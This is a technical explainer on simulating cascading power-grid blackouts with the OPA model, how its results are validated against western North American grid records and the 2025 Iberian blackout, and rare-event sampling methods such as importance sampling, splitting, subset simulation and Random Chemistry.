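A user has to supply a network model (lines and their limits, generators, and demand at each node) and a handful of parameters. Carreras, Reynolds-Barredo and colleagues, in *Validating the OPA cascading blackout model on a 19402 bus transmission network*, give the values they used for the western North American grid. For their smallest model, which has 1,553 buses (nodes) and 2,114 lines, these work out as follows:

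| Parameter | Value |
|---|---|
| Chance that a given line fails at random on a given day (p₀) | 0.00005 |
| Chance that an overloaded line trips (p₁) | 0.03 |
| Growth in demand | about 2% a year |
| Increase in a line's limit after a blackout | 7% |
| Spare generation that triggers new building | 20% |
| Time to build new generation | 365 days |
| Random daily variation in demand (standard deviation) | 7% |

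For each simulated day, the simulation outputs the load shed and the number of lines that went out at each repetition of the fast loop. Ranking the days by load shed gives an exceedance curve.

Their runs on this network each lasted 200,000 simulated days, or about 548 years. A random outage happens on roughly one day in ten, so each run contains about 20,000 outages that could start a cascade, though most are not followed by a second outage. If large blackouts were as frequent as the line fitted to the western record implies, a run would include about 24 that exceed a fifth of total demand, the equivalent of 30,000 MW. A rate estimated from 24 events still has a relative error of about 20%.

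The simulated years are repeated samples from a grid whose growth and upgrades have come into balance. They are not a forecast, since demand grows more than 20,000-fold over such a run. The researchers measure each blackout as a share of demand so that early and late years are comparable. Carreras and colleagues point out that the resulting curve describes long-run risk on an evolving grid, not short-term risk on a fixed one. A utility deciding whether to switch on a controller next year would want estimates of both.

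### Critical loading

The risk of a cascade increases with the load on the grid, and it rises sharply around a particular level called the critical loading.

Dobson and colleagues explain this with CASCADE, a model so simple that it has no network at all. It has 1,000 identical components, each with a random load spread evenly between some minimum and a limit of 1. A disturbance adds 0.0004 to every load, and any component pushed over its limit fails. Each failure then adds another 0.0004 to every other component. The average number of further failures that one failure causes is the number of components within 0.0004 of their limit:

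λ = 1,000 × 0.0004 / (limit − minimum load)

This λ, written without brackets, measures how strongly failures propagate. It is different from λ(x), the yearly rate of blackouts larger than x.

| Average load | λ | Chance that nothing fails | Sizes of the cascades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 61% | large cascades extremely rare |
| 0.8 | 1 | 37% | approximately a power law |
| 0.9 | 2 | 14% | 80% chance that all 1,000 components fail |

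When λ is below 1, each failure causes less than one more on average and cascades die out, but above 1 they tend to grow until every component has failed. At the critical loading, where λ equals 1, CASCADE produces a power law. Raising the average load from 0.8 to 0.9 makes total failure the most likely outcome.

Simulators with real networks also have a critical loading, though it isn't always so sharp. In OPA, the average blackout size starts to rise steeply at a certain level of demand, and blackout sizes follow a power law at that level. The University of Manchester's model, which uses full alternating-current power flow, gave a similar result on a realistic 1,000-bus European grid. A model of the western grid with 179 nodes showed a more gradual increase.

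Grid planners don't aim for the critical loading, so there must be another reason for a real grid to be near it. In OPA, the slow loop moves the grid there through the self-organization described earlier. A lightly loaded grid has few blackouts and upgrades, so its loading rises, while a heavily loaded one has many of both, so its loading falls. In one run, the average line loading settled at about 70% of the limit.

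For this balance to hold, an average line needs an upgrade about every three and a half years, because demand grows by 2% a year and each upgrade adds 7% to the line's capacity. OPA upgrades a line only when it is involved in a blackout, so an average line must be involved in one about that often.

The slow loop alone does not guarantee a power law. In *Critical behavior of power transmission network complex dynamics in the OPA model*, Carreras, Reynolds-Barredo and colleagues (2019) varied p₁ on an artificial 1,600-node grid with the slow loop running. Using Clauset's tests, they found that a power law was credible only for p₁ between about 0.018 and 0.028. Well outside that range, a lognormal distribution fitted better. So the heavy tail in OPA depends on how reliably overloaded lines stay in service, as well as on growth and upgrades. This weakens the claim that any growing grid will organise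 itself into a critical state, since a real grid's p₁ would also have to fall in a fairly narrow range.

A simulation can also produce a power law with the wrong slope. In a table by Dobson and colleagues, an OPA result for an artificial 382-node grid converts to a tail index α of about 0.6, while the North American load-shed data convert to about 1.0. At α = 0.6, a quarter of the blackouts above any threshold are more than ten times that threshold, compared with a tenth at α = 1.0.

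### How preventing small blackouts can cause large ones

Simulation gives some support to the warning that preventing small blackouts could make large ones more frequent. Dobson and colleagues report an experiment with OPA on a standard 118-bus test network. Overloaded lines could not trip when fewer than ten lines were overloaded, which represented operators who had become better at resolving small problems. A good learned controller would have much the same effect. After the simulated grid settled into a new balance, small events were rarer but large ones were more frequent.

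The likely reason is that fewer small blackouts mean fewer upgrades, so lines become more heavily loaded until larger blackouts trigger upgrades instead. Similarly, putting out every small forest fire lets brush build up and makes a huge fire more likely.

The paper plots the two distributions but doesn't report how much large events increased, and it measures size by the number of lines affected, without converting it to megawatts. It therefore gives no figure to apply to a real grid, but the earlier estimates for the western grid can be used to work out how large an increase would matter. By those estimates, large blackouts (above 1,000 MW) carry almost 3 times the risk of medium ones if cost is proportional to load shed, and about 12 times if cost rises faster than load shed. If a controller halved the number of medium blackouts, an increase in large ones of about 17% in the first case,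 or 4% in the second, would cancel the benefit. The western grid has only about 1.2 blackouts above 1,000 MW a year, so a utility would need many decades to detect either increase.

The main objection is that OPA upgrades a line only after a blackout, while real utilities also reinforce lines because of near misses and planning studies. The more upgrades depend on planning, the weaker the effect should be. Dobson and his co-authors acknowledge these other responses but describe them as less intense. They also call it an open question how close real grids are to the balance that OPA assumes, and accept that widespread local generation or drastic energy saving could suspend the growth in demand that drives the process. The effect is therefore plausible but unproven outside the simulator. A short trial of a controller would be a poor test of it, because the benefit appears immediately and the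 harm only after years of growth.

### The branching-process shortcut

Long OPA runs are slow. It is faster to measure λ from a modest number of simulated cascades and calculate the rest. *Testing Branching Process Estimators of Cascading Failure with Data from a Simulation* (Dobson, Kim and Wierzbicki, 2010) does this with a branching process, a model in which outages occur in stages and each outage independently produces a random number of outages in the next stage, with average λ.

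We can estimate λ by counting outages. Suppose one cascade has a single outage, another has two outages followed by one, and a third has three outages, one after another. Of the seven outages, four were initial and three came later. All seven could have caused more, so the estimate of λ is 3/7, or 0.43.

The other parameter, θ, describes the initial outages. Their number follows a Poisson distribution with parameter θ, leaving out the cases with no outage at all. The probability that a cascade has exactly r outages in total is then

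P(r) = θ (rλ + θ)^(r−1) e^(−rλ−θ) / [ r! (1 − e^(−θ)) ]

and, for λ below 1, the average total is

θ / [ (1 − λ)(1 − e^(−θ)) ]

For a 300-node test network with demand 5% above its normal level, Dobson and his co-authors estimated θ = 1.30 and λ = 0.47. Those values give an average of 1.8 initial outages, which propagation multiplies by 1/(1 − 0.47) to give a total of 3.4. According to the formula, about 30% of cascades stop at a single outage, 4.6% reach ten or more, 0.25% reach twenty or more, and about one in a million reaches fifty. They found that the calculated distribution matched well with that of at least 5,000 cascades simulated by OPA.

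Fifty cascades were enough to estimate λ with a standard deviation below 0.06. For moderate and large cascades, counting directly takes 10 to 100 times as many simulated cascades as the formula to reach the same accuracy. Simulating 5,000 cascades on this network took several days.

But the shortcut becomes unreliable as λ approaches 1, where large blackouts are most likely, partly because the multiplier 1/(1 − λ) magnifies errors in λ. In the example, an error of 0.05 in λ moves the average cascade only between 3.1 and 3.7 outages. If λ were 0.90, the same error would move it between 12 and 36, and at λ = 1 the formula gives an infinite average.

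The tail also changes. Cascade sizes follow a power law up to a size of roughly

r₀ = 1 / (λ − 1 − ln λ)

and fall off exponentially beyond it. For λ = 0.47, r₀ is about 4 outages. For λ = 0.90 it is about 190, and some 9% of cascades would reach fifty outages, compared with one in a million before. For λ = 0.99 it is about 20,000, which is nearly as many lines as there are in the most detailed OPA model of the western grid. At that point the size of the largest cascades depends on whatever finally stops them, such as load shedding or the grid splitting into islands. The branching process represents all of this with one number, the maximum number of lines that can fail, and nobody knows what it should be for a real grid. Cascades that hit this maximum also bias the standard estimate of λ downwards. Dobson and colleagues correct for the bias, but their correction needs the maximum as an input.

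They tested the method on seven cases across two networks, and the match was good in six. It was much poorer on the 300-node network with demand 25% above normal, even though the estimated λ was only 0.65, well below 1. They suspect that heavy loading forced extra lines to trip in the first few stages. A low estimate of λ therefore doesn't guarantee that the formula applies.

Even where it does, the formula counts tripped lines, but a blackout's effect on customers depends on how many megawatts of load are shed. Cascades can trip many lines without shedding any load.

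### How well OPA matches the western grid

Simulated blackouts are useful only if they resemble real ones. The most detailed comparison uses three models of the same western grid, with 1,553, 2,504 and 19,402 buses. Carreras and colleagues compared them with the NERC blackout record and with 8,864 line outages that one western utility had logged over ten years. They checked three main quantities:

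- the distribution of load shed, as a share of demand;
- the number of line outages per blackout;
- the average propagation λ at successive stages of a cascade.

They first searched for parameter values that made the 1,553-bus model fit. For the larger models, they kept most parameters the same and reduced p₀ and p₁ in proportion to the number of lines.

| Model | Lines | Share of lines in tree-like parts | p₁ | Match with the data |
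|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,553 buses | 2,114 | 11% | 0.030 | good |
| 2,504 buses | 3,345 | 19% | 0.019 | good |
| 19,402 buses, first attempt | 22,113 | 56% | 0.0028 | poor |
| 19,402 buses, second attempt | 22,113 | 56% | 0.0028, or 0.00028 on tree-like lines | good |

The first attempt at the largest model failed because of its tree-like parts, where lines branch outwards and customers have only one route to the main grid. Losing such a line always cuts somebody off, so OPA always upgrades it, whereas a line in the meshed part of the grid can often fail without a blackout. This upset the balance of upgrades between the two parts. Removing or simplifying the tree-like sections restored the good match. Keeping the full network but dividing p₁ by ten on the tree-like lines also worked, and that version took 50 days of computation to produce accurate results.

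The match at 2,504 buses is the most convincing of these results, because the researchers got it by applying a scaling rule to values chosen on another model. The matches at 1,553 and 19,402 buses are weaker evidence, since in both cases they adjusted p₁ until the output resembled the record they were comparing it with. They describe p₁ as a poorly determined physical parameter and say they kept it within a reasonable range, which is a fair defence of adjusting it, but the fit still isn't an independent test. They also found several sets of parameters that matched the 1,553-bus data reasonably well, though the sets were close to one another.

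In the 2019 study of artificial grids, OPA produced a credible power law when p₁ times the number of lines was between 43 and 66. For the p₁ that best reproduces the western record, this product is 63. That is encouraging because it falls within the range where OPA produces heavy tails, although near the upper edge.

The comparison also relies on line-outage data from a single utility, which the researchers had to assume was typical of the whole West. The blackout records include widespread storm damage, but OPA starts each cascade with independent line failures, so tuning p₁ to match the records may partly compensate for the missing storms.

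For a learned controller, the bigger problem is that the record comes from a grid run by human dispatchers, so the tuned p₁ partly reflects how well they handled overloads. Replacing them could change p₁, and a good match with the old record doesn't show by how much.

### What the simulators leave out

The changes that Carreras and colleagues made to OPA for the 19,402-bus grid improved its treatment of tree-like lines and of daily demand. They did not add voltage or any faster dynamics. Other simulators fill some of the gaps, and Dobson and colleagues describe several of them:

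- **Voltage.** The Manchester model includes reactive power, a rough treatment of generator instability, and emergency load shedding to prevent voltage collapse. TRELSS, an industry program, trips lines and generators for voltage violations on grids of up to 13,000 nodes.
- **Protection errors.** Relays can have hidden faults that show up only when a neighbouring line trips. Chen, Thorp and Dobson simulate these in detail, but with DC power flow.
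- **Timing and human decisions.** OPA has no clock within a day, so it cannot represent a dispatcher who acts two minutes too late. A model by Anghel, Werley and Motter follows disturbances and repairs through time and compares different operator policies for shedding load.

The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 shows how much these omissions can matter. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) gives this sequence:

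| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 10:30 | First significant swings in voltage |
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation disconnects in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls and the peninsula loses synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | All alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

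Earlier that day, Spanish and French operators had damped oscillations on the grid, but their measures also reduced the flow on transmission lines, which raised voltage. Spain controls voltage partly with shunt reactors, manually switched devices that absorb reactive power. Operators had disconnected some reactors when the oscillations lowered voltage. At 12:32 only about 58% of the reactor capacity was in service, and operators had no time to connect the rest.

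The generators did little to limit the voltage. Many renewable plants kept a fixed ratio between active and reactive power, so they did not respond to voltage, and some conventional plants absorbed less reactive power than the rules required. The margin between normal operation and disconnection was also very small. Spain's upper limit for normal operation was 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal, and Meyer-Tien, in *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*, notes that Spanish generators were allowed to disconnect at 435 or 440. Each generator that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, and voltage rose further.

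A DC power flow model could not have produced this sequence, because it gives every node the same fixed voltage and so rules out the initial voltage rise. In OPA, only lines trip, and only when they are overloaded. The Iberian lines were too lightly loaded, which would lower the risk in OPA, so the model gets the direction of the risk wrong here as well as its size.

Feeding the first disconnections into OPA by hand would not help much. The three groups of generators add up to 2,010 MW, about 8% of the load that Spain eventually lost. OPA normally maintains a 20% margin, so it would raise the output of other generators and shed load only if line limits prevented this. The simulated day would probably end with a blackout of at most about 2,000 MW, whereas both countries actually lost their whole load.

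Simulating such an event requires full alternating-current power flow, but that isn't enough. The Manchester model's emergency load shedding counters low voltage, but in Iberia shedding load could not stop the collapse. A suitable simulator would have to disconnect generators at high voltage and allow for the time staff need to switch reactors. It would also need the protection settings actually in use. ENTSO-E found that many of these differed from the requirements or did not suit the system's needs, so a model built from the official rules would have disconnected generators at the wrong voltages.

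Overvoltage may also be a recurring cause of blackouts. In April 2026, Balkan Green Energy News reported that another ENTSO-E investigation had found that it caused a blackout in North Macedonia. A controller trained on a DC simulator and rewarded for keeping line loadings low would learn nothing about this danger, and lower line loadings helped cause the blackout in Spain.

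## Reaching rare cascades with fewer simulations

Estimating the probability of rare cascades takes many simulations, whatever physics the simulator includes, because nearly every run ends without a large blackout. Several methods spend more of the computing time on runs that are more likely to end in one, then correct the estimate for the uneven sampling. On test grids, these methods have reduced the computation needed by factors ranging from about 2 to more than 100. But they can miss a whole class of blackouts and still produce a small estimated error, so their results need more checking than a simple count of blackouts in ordinary runs.

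### The cost of crude Monte Carlo

Crude Monte Carlo means running the unmodified simulator N times and counting the runs that end in a blackout larger than x. Each run is like the toss of a heavily biased coin, with variance p(1 − p), so the average of N runs has variance p(1 − p)/N. Dividing by p² gives the squared relative error:

(relative error)² = (1 − p) / (Np)

For small p, the squared relative error is almost exactly 1/(Np), where Np is the expected number of blackouts. A relative error of 10% therefore requires about 100 blackouts, however many runs that takes.

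| Probability per fault (p) | Runs for 10% error | Computing time | Return period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 10⁵ | 11 hours | 1 year |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁶ | 5 days | 10 years |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁷ | 46 days | 100 years |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁸ | 15 months | 1,000 years |

The return periods assume 1,000 faults a year, as in the earlier example. The computing times assume 0.4 seconds per cascade on one laptop, the speed Rezaei, Eppstein and Hines report in *Rapid Assessment, Visualization and Mitigation of Cascading Failure Risk in Power Systems* for a 2,383-bus model of the Polish grid. A hundred processors would cut the 15 months to about five days. However, that simulator uses DC power flow, and more detailed simulators are usually slower. Halving the error requires four times as many runs, which matters when measuring a modest difference between two ways of operating a grid.

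Stopping early gives a misleading answer. With p = 10⁻⁶, 100,000 runs have a 90% chance of producing no blackouts. The estimate is then zero, and so is its standard error under the usual formula.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures more common in the simulation and gives each run a weight that undoes the change. Let f(Z) be the probability of a particular cascade Z in the original simulator and g(Z) its probability in the modified one. The weight is w = f(Z)/g(Z), and the estimate is

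p̂ = (1/N) × (sum of the weights of all runs that end in a blackout larger than x)

This is right on average as long as the modified simulator can produce every large blackout that the original can.

In OPA, lines B and C of the three-line city both trip after line A with probability 0.03 × 0.03, so p = 0.0009. Suppose the modified simulator raises both probabilities from 0.03 to 0.3. The city then blacks out in 9% of runs. Each of these runs has a weight of (0.03/0.3)² = 0.01, so the expected estimate is still 0.09 × 0.01 = 0.0009. Crude Monte Carlo needs about 111,000 runs for a 10% error, while the modified simulation needs about 1,000.

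Guo, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Towards High-Efficiency Cascading Outage Simulation and Analysis in Power Systems*, apply the idea at each stage of a cascade, which they call sequential importance sampling:

1. Calculate every component's outage probability from the current state of the grid.
2. Multiply these probabilities by a factor η greater than 1, up to a cap.
3. Draw the outages at random, and record the ratio of the original to the modified probability of that draw, including the components that stayed in service.
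4. Repeat until a stage brings no new outage. The product of the recorded ratios is the weight of the run.

Their variance formula implies a squared relative error of (w₀ − p)/(Np), where w₀ is the average weight of the large blackouts that the original simulator produces. This is the crude Monte Carlo formula with w₀ in place of 1, so the method helps only if w₀ is below 1, as in the city example, where w₀ is 0.01.

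They tested it with OPA's fast loop on a standard 300-bus grid that serves 24,000 MW. For blackouts below 1,000 MW, 2,000 weighted runs gave almost the same probabilities as 50,000 crude ones. The crude runs produced no blackouts above 1,000 MW, but the weighted runs produced some of up to 1,400 MW, with an estimated probability near 10⁻⁸. Raising η to 2 produced blackouts above 2,000 MW, with a probability near 10⁻¹⁶.

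Those last two figures are unreliable, because another 2,000 runs could easily give very different ones. An estimate of 10⁻⁸ from 2,000 runs means that the weights of all the runs that got that far add up to only 0.00002, and there may have been just one such run. The larger η also made the estimates for blackouts below 600 MW worse than those from crude Monte Carlo, probably because a large η makes runs with few outages less likely and so gives them weights above 1.

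Guo and colleagues also used a real provincial grid in China with 1,122 buses and 52,000 MW of load. With 2,000 runs for each method, the variance of the weighted estimate compared with crude Monte Carlo as follows:

| Load shed above | Variance relative to crude Monte Carlo |
|---|---|
| 1,000 MW | 1.4 times as high |
| 2,000 MW | 0.7 times as high |
| 3,000 MW | 0.05 times as high |
| 4,000 MW and more | no crude events to compare with |

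At 3,000 MW, the method's variance is 20 times lower, so it needs only a twentieth as many runs as crude simulation for the same precision. At 1,000 MW, it needs slightly more runs than crude simulation. The factor of 20 is rough because it rests on very few blackouts. The crude variance implies a probability of about 2 in 100,000, so if the researchers repeated each experiment 75 times, as they did on the 300-bus grid, the crude runs contained only about three blackouts of that size.

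The simulator has to provide an explicit outage probability for every component at every stage. OPA does this, but many simulators trip a line whenever its flow passes a fixed limit, which leaves no probability to amplify. With those simulators, an analyst has to change the random inputs instead, such as demand or the choice of initial fault.

Choosing a good modification is difficult. In *Safe Cross-Entropy-Based Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulations*, Gao and Karniadakis (2025) describe the ideal one, which simulates only failures, in their original proportions. Every run would then have a weight of p, so a single run would be enough to find p. But constructing this distribution requires already knowing p. The cross-entropy method approximates it by running a batch of simulations, fitting a new distribution to the worst runs, and repeating.

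Almada, Pagnier and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Dynamic N-1 Screening*, used this method on the 118-bus test grid to estimate how often a brief fault on one line overloads other equipment in the seconds that follow. Such an overload is only a possible first step in a cascade. They adapted the distribution over 15 rounds of 200 runs, shifting it each time towards the 20 worst runs, then froze it and drew fresh runs for the estimate. Run times were about 4 to 7 times lower than with crude Monte Carlo, but they caution that their results do not establish equal precision, so it isn't clear how much of the difference is a real saving.

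### Splitting

Splitting leaves every probability in the simulator alone. It copies the runs that come closer to a large blackout and drops the rest. Kim, Bucklew and Dobson (2013), in *Splitting Method for Speedy Simulation of Cascading Blackouts*, applied it to cascades in order to estimate the distribution of blackout sizes. In general, the method works like this:

1. Choose a level function, which is a score for how close a run is to failure, such as the number of lines out or the load shed so far. Set a series of rising levels, ending at the blackout size of interest.
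2. Start N runs and stop each one when it reaches the first level or when its cascade ends.
3. Copy the states of the runs that reached the level until there are N again, and continue each copy with new random numbers.
4. Repeat for each further level.

If P₁ is the share of runs that reach the first level, P₂ the share of the next batch that reach the second, and so on for m levels, the estimate is

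p̂ = P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₘ

The saving can be very large because each factor is a fairly common event. Suppose that p is 10⁻⁶ and that six stages each have probability 0.1. If all the samples are independent, the squared relative errors of the stages add up:

(relative error)² ≈ 6 × (1 − 0.1) / (0.1 × N) = 54/N

A 10% error then takes N = 5,400 runs per stage, or 32,400 in total, compared with 100 million for crude Monte Carlo. The same calculation for other numbers of stages gives:

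| Stages | Probability of each | Runs per stage | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (crude Monte Carlo) | 10⁻⁶ | 100,000,000 | 100,000,000 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 199,800 | 399,600 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 29,700 | 89,100 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 5,400 | 32,400 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 2,000 | 40,000 |

Most of the gain comes from the first split, and adding stages beyond about six brings no further gain. In practice the gain is smaller because the samples are not independent. Copies share the history of the run they came from, and in a bad case all the runs in the last stage descend from a handful in the first. If this cut the effective number of samples to a fifth, each stage would need 27,000 runs, and the method would still reduce the number of simulations by a factor of more than 600. This calculation assumes that the level function predicts well which runs will end in a large blackout.

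The simulator must be able to save its state in the middle of a cascade and restart from there. The simulation must also include randomness after the restart. If only the initial conditions are random and the simulator then follows fixed rules, every run restarted from the same saved state will repeat the same cascade.

### Subset simulation

Subset simulation works in that situation. It uses the same product of conditional probabilities, but it makes small changes to the random inputs of a bad run and simulates it again from the start instead of continuing a run from the middle.

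In 2026, Li, Xu and colleagues, in *Towards Efficient Probabilistic Simulations of Cascading Outages in Power Systems*, tested it on the 118-bus grid with two wind farms and two solar plants added, each of 50 MW. Demand, wind and sunshine varied at random, with a standard deviation of 5% for demand. Every run began with the loss of the same line, after which the most overloaded line tripped, then the next, until no overload remained. They defined a rare cascade as one with more than 14 line outages. The procedure was:

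1. Draw 2,000 sets of inputs and simulate a cascade for each.
2. Set the first level so that the worst 20% of the runs exceed it, and keep those as seeds.
3. Generate new inputs near the seeds. After converting each input to a standard normal variable ζ, the new value is 0.8ζ + 0.6Z, where Z is a fresh standard normal draw. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, the new value has the same distribution as the old one.
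4. Simulate the new inputs. If the cascade is still above the level, keep them, and otherwise keep a second copy of the old inputs.
5. Continue until there are 2,000 samples above the level, then set the next level and repeat.

With M stages, the estimate is

p̂ = 0.2^(M−1) × (share of the last 2,000 samples with more than 14 outages)

This took four stages and 103 seconds, compared with 956 seconds for 100,000 crude runs. The two distributions of cascade size looked very similar, with a peak at six outages. The estimated probability of a rare cascade was 0.0058. It rose to 0.053 when the wind and solar plants had a capacity of 100 MW each, and fell to 0.014 at 200 MW. For five other initial faults, the probability ranged from 0.0004 to 0.048. These probabilities all assume that a particular line has already failed, so they are not yearly rates.

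Li and colleagues report an efficiency gain of more than nine times, but they don't compare the methods at equal precision. With independent samples, 2,000 runs per stage would give a relative error of about 8% at p = 0.0058. Crude Monte Carlo would need about 27,000 runs to reach the same error, which would take about 260 seconds at the speed they report. The real gain is therefore at most about 2.5 times, and less if the samples are strongly correlated. At p = 0.053, crude Monte Carlo would reach a 10% error in about 17 seconds, so there would be no need for another method.

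The saving should grow as events become rarer. By the same calculation, it is about 20 times at p = 0.0004, the lowest probability the study reports. But the study does not test the method at 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁶, where crude Monte Carlo becomes impractical and a method like this would be most useful. It also reports no repeated runs or error bars, so it gives no direct evidence of how much the estimate varies between runs.

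Subset simulation requires only control over the simulator's random inputs and a score at the end of each run, so it can treat the simulator as a black box.

### Random Chemistry

Random Chemistry searches for small sets of outages that trigger a large blackout and then adds up their probabilities. Researchers developed it to search genetic data, and Eppstein and Hines (2012) adapted it to power grids. Rezaei, Hines and Eppstein (2014), in *Estimating Cascading Failure Risk with Random Chemistry*, turned it into a way of estimating risk. They counted a blackout as large if it shed at least 5% of demand. One search goes as follows:

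1. Disconnect 80 lines at random. This usually causes a large blackout within a few tries.
2. Try random subsets of 40 of those lines until one of them also causes a large blackout.
3. Do the same with 20 lines, then 14, 10, 7 and 5. After 20 failed tries at any size, start again from step 1.
4. Among the last five lines, test every pair, then larger combinations, until one causes a large blackout.

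The result is a minimal set, meaning that the blackout would not have been large without every one of its outages. On the Polish grid, a successful search took about 47 simulations. That grid has 2,896 lines and transformers, which form about 4.2 million possible pairs, and only 540 of those pairs trigger a large blackout. Finding one of them by picking pairs at random would take almost 8,000 simulations.

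Many searches together give a collection of minimal sets. For sets of k outages, the estimated risk is

Rₖ = (Mₖ / Fₖ) × sum over the sets found of (load shed × probability of all k outages)

where Fₖ is the number of different sets found and Mₖ is an estimate of how many exist. Risk here means the expected load shed. Leaving the load shed out of the sum, and including only sets whose blackout is larger than x, would give the approximate probability of a blackout larger than x.

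The estimate of Mₖ comes from how often the search finds a set that it has already found. If each find were equally likely to be any of the Mₖ sets, regardless of earlier finds, the expected number of different sets after i finds would be Mₖ × [1 − (1 − 1/Mₖ)^i]. With 540 sets, 540 finds would produce about 341 different ones. Some sets are much easier to find than others, so Rezaei and colleagues fitted a more flexible curve. They estimated 540 pairs, which they confirmed by testing every pair, and about 64,000 triples, of which they had found 38,212.

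They compared the resulting risk with crude Monte Carlo after equal numbers of simulations:

| Simulations | Crude Monte Carlo (95% interval) | Random Chemistry (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 53.0 kW (44.5 to 62.8) | 50.25 kW (50.07 to 50.36) |
| 20 million | 50.3 kW (48.3 to 52.3) | 50.48 kW (50.46 to 50.49) |

The risk is only about 50 kilowatts on a grid that serves 24,600 MW because the average includes all the hours in which nothing goes wrong. The Random Chemistry estimate settled after about 100,000 simulations, or 11 hours of computing. The crude Monte Carlo estimates had not fully settled after 20 million, or 92 days. This is the largest measured speedup of any method covered here, and the most convincing comparison with crude Monte Carlo. Rezaei and colleagues cite speedups of only 2 to 10 times for earlier sampling methods applied to cascades.

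The speed depends on two assumptions, one of which is that adding further outages to a dangerous set doesn't change the size of the blackout. In a test that simulated every triple containing a dangerous pair, the estimate of total risk rose by only 0.6%.

The other assumption, that initial outages are independent, is much more doubtful. A typical line in their model is out of service with probability 0.00011, so two particular lines are out together with probability about 1.3 × 10⁻⁸. If 1% of the first line's outages come from storms that also take out the second, the joint probability is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, nearly 90 times higher. Their crude Monte Carlo runs can't reveal this error because they used the same assumption.

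Random Chemistry can use any simulator that takes a list of outages and returns the load shed, provided the same list always gives the same result. In OPA, the same initial outages sometimes cause a large blackout and sometimes don't, so there would be no fixed set of blackout-causing combinations for the search to find.

The speed makes it practical to compare ways of running a grid. On a 73-bus test grid, Rezaei and colleagues chose generator outputs at each level of demand by minimising cost while obeying the N-1 rule. The risk of very large blackouts was highest at about 70% of normal demand and then fell, because at higher demand the grid relied more on local generators and less on long-distance lines. A more expensive rule that scaled all generators up and down together almost eliminated the risk of large blackouts. So the choice of control rule can greatly change the risk of large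 blackouts on the same grid with the same demand, and obeying the N-1 rule doesn't prevent this.

### How a precise estimate can be wrong

The most dangerous errors occur when the sampling almost never produces one type of blackout. Suppose the three-line city can also lose power through a substation failure, which has probability 0.001 after the initial fault. The true probability of a total blackout is then about 0.0019. Suppose also that an analyst has tuned the importance sampling to sample line overloads more often, and that this has cut the simulated probability of a substation failure to 0.00001. Any run with a substation failure then has a weight of about 100.

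In about 99 out of 100 studies with 1,000 runs, no substation failure occurs. The estimate is then near 0.0009, less than half the true value, with a reported error of about 10%. In the remaining study, one substation failure adds 100/1,000 = 0.1 to the estimate, making it about 50 times the true value. The average over many studies is correct, but almost no study is close to it. If the tuning had cut the substation failure's probability to zero, even the average would be too low.

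An adaptive method can introduce this mistake by accident. The cross-entropy method shifts probability towards the failures it has already produced, which makes all others less likely to be sampled. Gao and Karniadakis guard against this by mixing in a heavy-tailed distribution that keeps producing unusual inputs. Almada and colleagues let each line's probability fall by at most 10% per round, so after 15 rounds every line keeps at least a fifth of its original chance of being the initial fault. The choice of line can therefore multiply a weight by at most about 5.

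Weights also tend to become more uneven as simulations get longer, because each stage multiplies each weight by another ratio. After many stages, a few runs can have nearly all the weight, and the estimate is then no better than one based on those runs alone.

Splitting and subset simulation have no weights of this kind, but they can get stuck. Wang, Dueñas-Osorio and colleagues (2025) studied the problem in *Outperforming Subset Simulation by Skipping*, using a 14-bus grid for which 100 million crude runs were feasible as a comparison. They looked for combinations of damaged components that force the grid to shed more than 53.5% of demand, an event with probability 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. There were more than 300 such combinations, and some had little in common with any other. Subset simulation moves in small steps from one bad case to the next, so it may never reach an isolated group of failures if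 the cases in between are harmless.

The modified method tries once more from the same starting point when a step lands on a harmless case. With the same total number of simulations, and over 200 independent repeats of each method, it found more of the combinations and gave more accurate estimates than the original. The difference was larger for a rarer event, with a probability of 10⁻⁵. This suggests that tests at moderate probabilities may overstate how well a method will perform at very low ones. The experiment did not simulate cascades and only calculated the load that the damaged grid could still serve, but there is little reason to expect cascades on a large grid to be less fragmented.

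A poor level function causes a similar failure. If the score is the number of overloaded lines, splitting will tend to drop runs in which the lines are lightly loaded and voltage is rising, as it was in Spain in April 2025. Suppose two mechanisms each cause a blackout with probability 10⁻⁶, and the score tracks only one of them. The estimate will usually be close to 10⁻⁶, although the true probability is 2 × 10⁻⁶.

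Even Random Chemistry's results on the Polish grid include a 95% interval that was too narrow. After a million simulations the interval was 50.07 to 50.36 kW, but the later estimate was 50.48 kW. Rezaei and colleagues attribute the change to a better estimate of the number of dangerous triples. They had calculated the interval by resampling the sets already found, which can't account for sets still missing. The error was only about 0.5%, so it did no harm here, but the same calculation would give an equally narrow interval if the missing sets mattered more.

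### Checking the estimate

The simplest check is to repeat the whole procedure with new random numbers, including any tuning of the weights or levels, and to calculate the error from the spread of the results. This reveals an unstable method, but it is a poor way to detect that a type of failure is missing. If each repeat has a 5% chance of reaching an isolated group of failures, there is a 60% chance that ten repeats all miss it, and the spread of their results will then not show the omission.

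Changing the method between repeats therefore also helps. An analyst can run splitting with several level functions, such as line overloads, voltage and load shed. If the estimates clearly differ, at least one of them is wrong. Where the simulator allows both, comparing splitting with a search like Random Chemistry is a stronger test because the two find failures in different ways.

For importance sampling, a common diagnostic is the effective number of samples among the runs that end in failure:

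(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

If the effective sample size is 3 when 500 runs ended in failure, a few runs with large weights dominate the estimate. A high value doesn't prove that the estimate is accurate. In the substation example, every failure in the typical study has the same weight of 0.01, so the effective sample size is as high as it can be, even though the estimate misses half the risk.

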